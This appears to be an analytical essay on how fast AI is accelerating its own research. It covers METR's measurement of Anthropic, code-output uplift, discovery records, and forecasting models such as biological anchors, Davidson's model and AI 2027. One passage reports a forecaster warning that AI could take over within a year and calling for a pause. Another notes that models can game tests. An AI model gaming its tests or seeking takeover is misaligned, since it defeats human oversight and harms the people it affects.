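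The labour uplift needed to make software improve three times as fast also falls, from about 7 if research compute stays on its old trend to 3 if compute rises in step with labour. In either case, the uplift would then have to grow to maintain that pace as ideas became harder to find.

METR's statement about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments have their own share of the chips. But Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives and does not measure it directly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports only how fast the total grew. Research compute could have grown faster than the total if Anthropic gave it a larger share, but chips used for experiments can't serve customers or train the next model. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, Tadepalli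 assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same, and admits that this is probably false. AI's share would return to 80 percent if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computing power.

METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's 44 percent may both be right, because they can measure different things. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had produced more ideas to test, most of the acceleration would disappear without AI. But if the company kept using AI and its research compute returned to its old path, it would lose only the part of the acceleration that came from the extra chips. The second scenario is more relevant to a software explosion, in which progress has to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips.

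Tadepalli's argument also weakens one conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Davidson argues that extra labour has already about doubled progress without running into a shortage of computing power, and that this rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks. The doubling is weaker evidence against those views if research compute rose along with labour. But Davidson changes his view of bottlenecks only slightly, and thinks they could still appear later. He changes his mind more about how much useful research labour each improvement in AI provides.

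Better data could settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public know how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has published one measure of the labour uplift that covers several years, the amount of code each contributor added. It stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. It reached 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

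Kwa (2026), writing at METR, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If research output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The result barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other.

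| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.1 |

If the elasticity is low, researchers gain little from extra code and move their time to other work, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. The hours this frees would raise their output. If the elasticity is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough. With fixed proportions, the amount of code could only double, because other work would limit it. The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck in the rest of a researcher's job, provided the extra code is useful.

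Some of the extra code probably doesn't reflect higher productivity. AI may use more lines than a person for the same purpose. The central estimate from METR's earlier experiment was 1.83 times as many. Kwa corrects for this and allows for a smaller speed-up on important code than on routine code, which gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also have AI write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's final estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone, though others at METR disagree.

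In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 2.8 would make software improve 1.8 times as fast. If half of all progress comes from software, overall progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast. So Anthropic's code output in the spring explains less than half of the doubling that METR reported in the autumn. The rest could come from AI's help with other work, improvements in AI over the summer, extra research compute or causes unrelated to AI. Kwa's estimate is also well below Cotra's estimate of ten, although hers is for a later date and covers all research work.

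Surveys do not close this gap. In a survey by METR (2026), people who use AI at work reported working three times as fast with it, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In Anthropic's March survey of its own staff, the median response was four times the output. When Anthropic used survey results in a risk report, METR (2026) objected that they helped little in judging the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

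### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. Naam used the ECI score of each company's model to estimate the time horizon METR would find. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as the one Google reported.

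By the same method, Naam puts the 80 percent horizon of the best AI on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

The benchmark side of this comparison is an extrapolation, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula linking scores to horizons on much weaker models. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. Suppose the odds of success are h/t, as in the earlier example, and the 50 percent horizon, h, is 16 hours. The 80 percent horizon is then 4 hours. If 15 percent of real tasks are impossible because the request is unclear or a file is missing, AI has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach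 80 percent overall, and its 80 percent horizon falls to one hour. If 19 percent are impossible, it falls to 12 minutes.

Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibilities that the ECI is the wrong measure and that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Real work also includes unclear requests and missing files, so his figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not change the growth rate, and four months at one company is a short period for measuring whether the gap is widening.

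METR's November tests support Naam's distinction between clear and unclear tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Anthropic's results, however, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Progress can therefore be fast on vaguely described work too, at least in programming.

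### Discoveries in the public record

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should become more frequent. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) searched public records for a change of pace around January. The clearest change was in the discovery of software security flaws.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
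| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI helped find at least 15 of the new cURL flaws and 18 of the OpenSSL ones. The number of serious flaws generally increased less than the number of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, newly reported flaws rose 45 percent, while known cases of attackers using a flaw rose only 10 percent, though attacks often come months after a flaw is reported.

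Mathematics probably sped up too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a large public archive nearly doubled between January and July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. METR called this weak evidence. It now understates the change, because in November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of the lists.

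METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic progress, even though algorithms are the closest of these subjects to AI research. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware, and only one small change to it was credited to a language model. People and AI have both set speed records for training NanoGPT, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a small part of the total gain.

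Anthropic's internal results look very different. Its models have to speed up a piece of training code, and Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Code that can run 52 times as fast has a lot of room for improvement, whereas contestants have worked for years on the NanoGPT record. AI may be much better at finding large, easy speed-ups than at improving code that has few of them left. METR lists other possible reasons for the difference between fields. For example, people have spent a great deal on using AI to find security flaws, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret.

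Revenue, another public measure, can mislead in a different way, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate while each one grows at a steady rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company earns 10 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and then 1,270, which is growth of 3.6-fold, 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold.

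### Which shapes fit a doubled pace?

A doubled pace is hard to reconcile with exponential growth at a constant rate since 2023. It also casts doubt on the idea that AI is approaching a ceiling on tasks a computer can mark, because progress on those tasks should then be slowing. A slow tail remains plausible for work that needs judgement and for the use of AI outside the companies that make it. The evidence in these two areas is thinner and includes OpenAI's short horizons on real work and the lack of acceleration in public algorithms.

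Feedback could have doubled the pace of progress without starting an explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a feedback loop with a constant strength of 0.5, half of what an explosion needs, doubles the long-run growth rate but doesn't keep raising it. Anthropic's staff surveys allow a very rough estimate of the loop's present strength. Reported uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October. At dprkay's figure of 29 AECI points a year, the index rose about 17 points in that period, so uplift grew by 7 percent per point. An explosion requires 15 percent per point under Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, or about 7 percent under their more favourable estimate of algorithmic progress. However, the two surveys used different methods, and the comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress on both indices.

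The pace in October 2026 is therefore compatible with very different futures. In the table, the old pace is 1 and the assumed pace in October 2026 is 2. In the last two rows, the pace rose smoothly to 2 over the preceding 12 months.

| Cause of the doubling | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new technique that runs out within a year | 2 | between 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Feedback below the threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 |
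| A pace that doubles every year | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| A hyperbola | 2 | 4 | infinite |

METR's public figures fit both a gradual rise in pace and a sudden change in October 2025 followed by a steady, faster pace. Even with a year of data, the 95 percent interval for the pace ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so six more months of scores may not be enough to tell a steady pace of 2 from one that has risen to 2.8. A pace of 4 would be much easier to recognise.

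## What do forecasters' models predict?

The data still fit several curves, so any forecast of takeoff depends on assumptions about what drives progress. Since 2020, forecasters have written these assumptions into computer models. Most of the models estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to match people and how soon developers will reach that amount. They differ in how much AI contributes to research before then. Progress accelerates in a model where AI contributes early and strongly, while a model with no contribution gives a date for matching people but no takeoff.

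### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could train an AI that matches people, using the human brain as a guide to the computing power this would take. She started with a range of estimates for the number of operations that training would need with 2020 algorithms, including some probability that no number would be enough. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, and how fast the largest training run would grow as chips got cheaper and spending rose. In her model, human-level AI arrives when the largest run meets the falling requirement. Her median date was 2050.

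This model assumes that AI does no research, so effective compute continues to grow exponentially at its existing rate when it passes the human level.

The most subjective input is how much effective compute human-level AI requires, and it matters less the faster effective compute grows. If effective compute triples every year, a tenfold higher requirement delays human-level AI by about two years. At the recent pace of 15-fold growth a year, the delay is only ten months.

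Cotra's largest known error was in the pace of algorithmic progress. In a retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra and Tom Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but estimated that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when the true figure was 200 percent. Over six years, the first rate makes algorithms about five times as efficient and the second more than 700 times. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition.

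### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's framework but lets AI affect its own development. Algorithms and chips improve with research effort, following equations like Charles Jones's, and research spending grows as AI becomes more valuable. AI also takes over some research tasks before it can do everything. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's intellectual work, it would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

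The length of takeoff then depends on what he calls the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times as much effective compute AI needs to do all intellectual tasks as to do the first 20 percent, weighted by their economic value. His best guess was 10,000. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, developers would cross that gap in 3.4 years. In his simulations, automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster, which would cut it to about 16 months.

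Nobody has measured the gap. It might be small, because human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model takes only about ten times as much training compute. But machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1700, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest. If AI does its first 20 percent by relying on special strengths, such as memory and tirelessness, the gap could be enormous.

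The table gives Davidson's probabilities for how long AI takes to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks.

| Length of takeoff | Main estimate | Lower training requirement | Counting only AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

The main estimate assumes that human-level AI needs 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and the next column assumes 10³¹. Takeoff is faster with the lower requirement because it happens while developers can still multiply their spending quickly. The last column measures takeoff from the point when AI automates 20 percent of AI research. Takeoff starts sooner and lasts longer by this measure because Davidson expects AI to automate its own research earlier than most work.

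The model's curve usually shows a late transition without any jump. Davidson also expected superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI, unless people chose to go slower. But he expected the economy to take about ten years to go from using AI in a fifth of tasks to using it in nearly all of them. He gave a 15 percent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it became able to disempower humanity.

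Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, extends the same method to the whole economy. Investors put part of output into chips and research, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment, so growth accelerates as automation spreads. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the model has over forty parameters. The most important is probably the compute needed for full automation, which GATE sets much as Cotra did. With the median settings, human-level AI arrives in 2034. Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it, but newer data on computing power and algorithms move that to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

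### The curve behind *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They revised it using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027* compares the story to an 80th-percentile fast scenario and adds that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028.

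One of the two forecasting methods behind the story extends METR's time horizons. The forecasters started from early 2025, when the best AI had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. They gave about 40 percent probability to steady doubling and about 40 percent to each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. A superhuman coder arrives when the horizon reaches a threshold, which Eli Lifland set at ten years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. A further calculation moves the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

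The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code and concluded that the accelerating curve was largely assumed rather than inferred from data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The table, which leaves out the adjustment for faster research, shows how little the threshold then matters.

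| Horizon that counts as a superhuman coder | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |

The starting point hardly matters either. If the best AI of 2025 could do only tasks that take 15 nanoseconds, the accelerating curve would still reach ten-year tasks in under 45 months. When a Reddit user made this change in the forecast's simulation, which mixes both curves, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The 10 percent figure was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, yet it had no range of uncertainty.

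Lifland and his colleagues had offered several arguments for acceleration. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that the length of tasks AI can do had doubled faster since 2024, but a switch to a faster steady exponential would explain that just as well. Lifland and his colleagues also thought that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this for AI, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

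Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He accepted some of its points, disagreed about method, and gave the 10 percent figure a range in a revised version. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, still defend acceleration by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so its horizon must become infinite at some point. That follows from how METR defines a horizon, but it doesn't establish when this will happen or justify a rate of 10 percent over any other.

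### Coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which divides takeoff into stages. In the first, AI learns to write all of a company's code, so researchers can run experiments faster. In the second, it develops "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. The third begins with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

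The inputs are effective compute, computing power for experiments, human labour and the skill of the AI itself. METR's horizons determine only how much effective compute the first stage needs. After that, the most important parameter is how quickly research taste improves. Better taste speeds up progress, which produces AI with better taste. A strong enough loop causes an intelligence explosion even without extra chips or faster coding; otherwise, superintelligence comes only after computing power increases.

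The same equations therefore produce both a late transition and a slow tail. With Lifland's settings, 26 percent of simulations went from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year and 43 percent in under three, so most took longer than three years. In his own forecast, he raised the three-year figure to 60 percent because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

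The new model put the first stage roughly three to five years later than the old one did, mostly because of different assumptions about how much partial automation speeds up research, and less because of new data. This supports titotal's point that assumptions largely determined the result. Lifland's model put the median for automated coding in late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for scarce data and mistakes in the model.

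The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The faster doubling saves 15 months over ten doublings, while the shorter required horizon saves only about 1.6 doublings, or six months.

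In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. A speedup of 1 means AI gives no help, so they tracked the excess over 1, which doubles when engineers go from two to three times their original speed. The new method made their dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the three, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

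### The update of November 2026

Within three months, METR's assessment of Anthropic indicated that AI was speeding up progress more than these forecasts had predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is consistent with METR's figures, since 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November.

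All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

They compared several simple extrapolations with their model's simulations, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026.

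| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Progress in AI's help with research, per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how much work AI does | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own uplift | mid-2028 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |

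Most of the extrapolations give dates within two years, even though they leave out any further speed-up from automation. They reach these dates by extending a faster recent trend, so the dates don't depend on an intelligence explosion. But the methods are not independent, because they draw on many of the same few months of progress at one company, and two of them use staff reports about their own productivity.

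The filtered model gives an earlier date because it allows for further automation and because the simulations that pass its filter usually start with better research taste, about that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When Lifland and his colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 times in six months is slower than in most simulations that pass the first filter.

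The February 2027 date deserves less weight than its place at the bottom of the table might suggest. It comes from a filter that keeps fewer than one simulation in 25, so it relies on the model's most extreme settings. If the model failed for a different reason, the remaining simulations may match the figure of 1.7 without matching its cause. The figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3, and 80 percent of that range is 1.2 to 2.4. If Karthik Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, AI's contribution is only about 1.4.

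The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong, both in the model's parameters and in its structure. They reached no strong conclusion.

### How much depends on judgement?

The AI Futures Model treats research taste as one skill. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) splits it in two, using a variant he built with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers try ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale. "Validity" is how well the gain on a test matches something of real value, such as a more useful model. Transfer is easy to practise because the full-scale run shows whether researchers correctly predicted how much of the gain would survive. Validity is much harder to score because a model can do well on a test by gaming it and real-world results take time.

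In the original model, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both skills improve that fast in the variant, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the original model's date of July 2027. If validity improves by only half a standard deviation per year of progress, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

Cutting one parameter sixfold therefore delays TED-AI by 20 months. At the pace of 2025, validity would take six years to improve as much as the original model assumes it does in one. The delay is much shorter than that because everything else keeps accelerating, so each calendar year brings several years' worth of progress at the old pace. Even with this bottleneck, the curve shows a late transition. However, half a standard deviation is ronbodkin's own assumption, and a lower figure would stretch the transition further.

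Redwood Research gives a reason to expect a large difference between the two skills. When work is easy to check, developers can train AI on it, and the AI can also notice its own mistakes and keep trying. Developers can score some tasks that the AI can't easily check while working, and AI seems to do much worse at these than at tasks where it can check itself.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects more broadly that the AI Futures forecasters treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as more of the same research. People who expect a longer wait usually dispute this step, because AI would have to gather data from fields outside computing. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings should not change the mind of anyone who expects a delay at this step.

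He also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as the recent calculations require. If AI made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, to losing its AI. The 98 percent figure follows if output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, since a sevenfold gain then equals 49 times the staff. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their colleagues or 30 percent of their team's computing power. Those answers imply that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as productive.

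The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli himself thinks the true uplift is higher than 1.3, though not by much. He adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals in public models. Catching up should have been very hard if better private models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage in research.

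### Takeover within a year, or no transition

Christiano, who devised the best-known test for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in talks and a podcast in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause in development until security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) are much better. If AI did take over that soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

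Mowshowitz's own forecast is less extreme. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people changed their forecasts too suddenly in November, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. The criticism is fair for anyone who ignored the companies, but outside confirmation of a company's account is still new evidence.

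Arvind Narayanan expects no transition of this kind, because he thinks people will keep doing the work between the tasks. One extrapolation in the table above extends Anthropic's chart of automation levels to late 2027. Narayanan predicts from the same chart that nothing special will happen as the line for Level 4 approaches 100 percent. Level 5, the highest, is still at zero.

He also doubts that making researchers more productive speeds up science. For decades, individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse, since researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. But a company can measure whether its next model is better far sooner than a scientific field can judge a theory, so the pattern may be weaker in AI research. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice its old level or keeps rising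 after most of its tasks are automated, that will be strong evidence against his prediction.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
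| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

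Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts. Todd's estimate that frontier AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

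Todd's mathematics forecast shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the rate of progress without being wrong about its shape. He expected FrontierMath scores to rise from 32 percent at the end of 2026 to 97 percent in 2030. They actually rose from 40 to 94 percent in about nine months. In log odds, that is roughly three to four times the pace he expected, but his forecast and the result would each fit a straight line on that scale.

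He mainly blames two mistakes, one about the rate of progress and one about the scale. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. He made a third mistake about the shape of the trend, giving too little weight to the chance that progress would accelerate again.

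### Was the rate wrong, or the shape?

The older models were mostly wrong about the rate. Cotra's assumption that algorithms improve by a constant percentage held up better than the percentage she chose. Earlier forecasts that also used the brain as a yardstick gave unstable dates even when the method stayed the same. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg both chose the late 2020s, which now looks much closer.

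Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. At 65 percent, the takeoff that the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, but the curve would keep the same shape. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

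Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests that technical forecasts deserve more trust than political and cultural ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that reason in written notes to themselves, and AI agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. He had trends on graphs to extrapolate for the technical predictions but not for the others. This is a particular problem for predicting a slow tail, because regulation and deliberate pauses could cause one.

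The shape of a forecast depends mainly on the feedback from AI to AI research, and the record of that feedback is short and erratic. In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17 percent as much as the scenario had predicted for that date. By November, the team judged the same effect to be five months ahead of the scenario. Weakening the feedback in a model to match the February estimate would have made its forecast for November worse.
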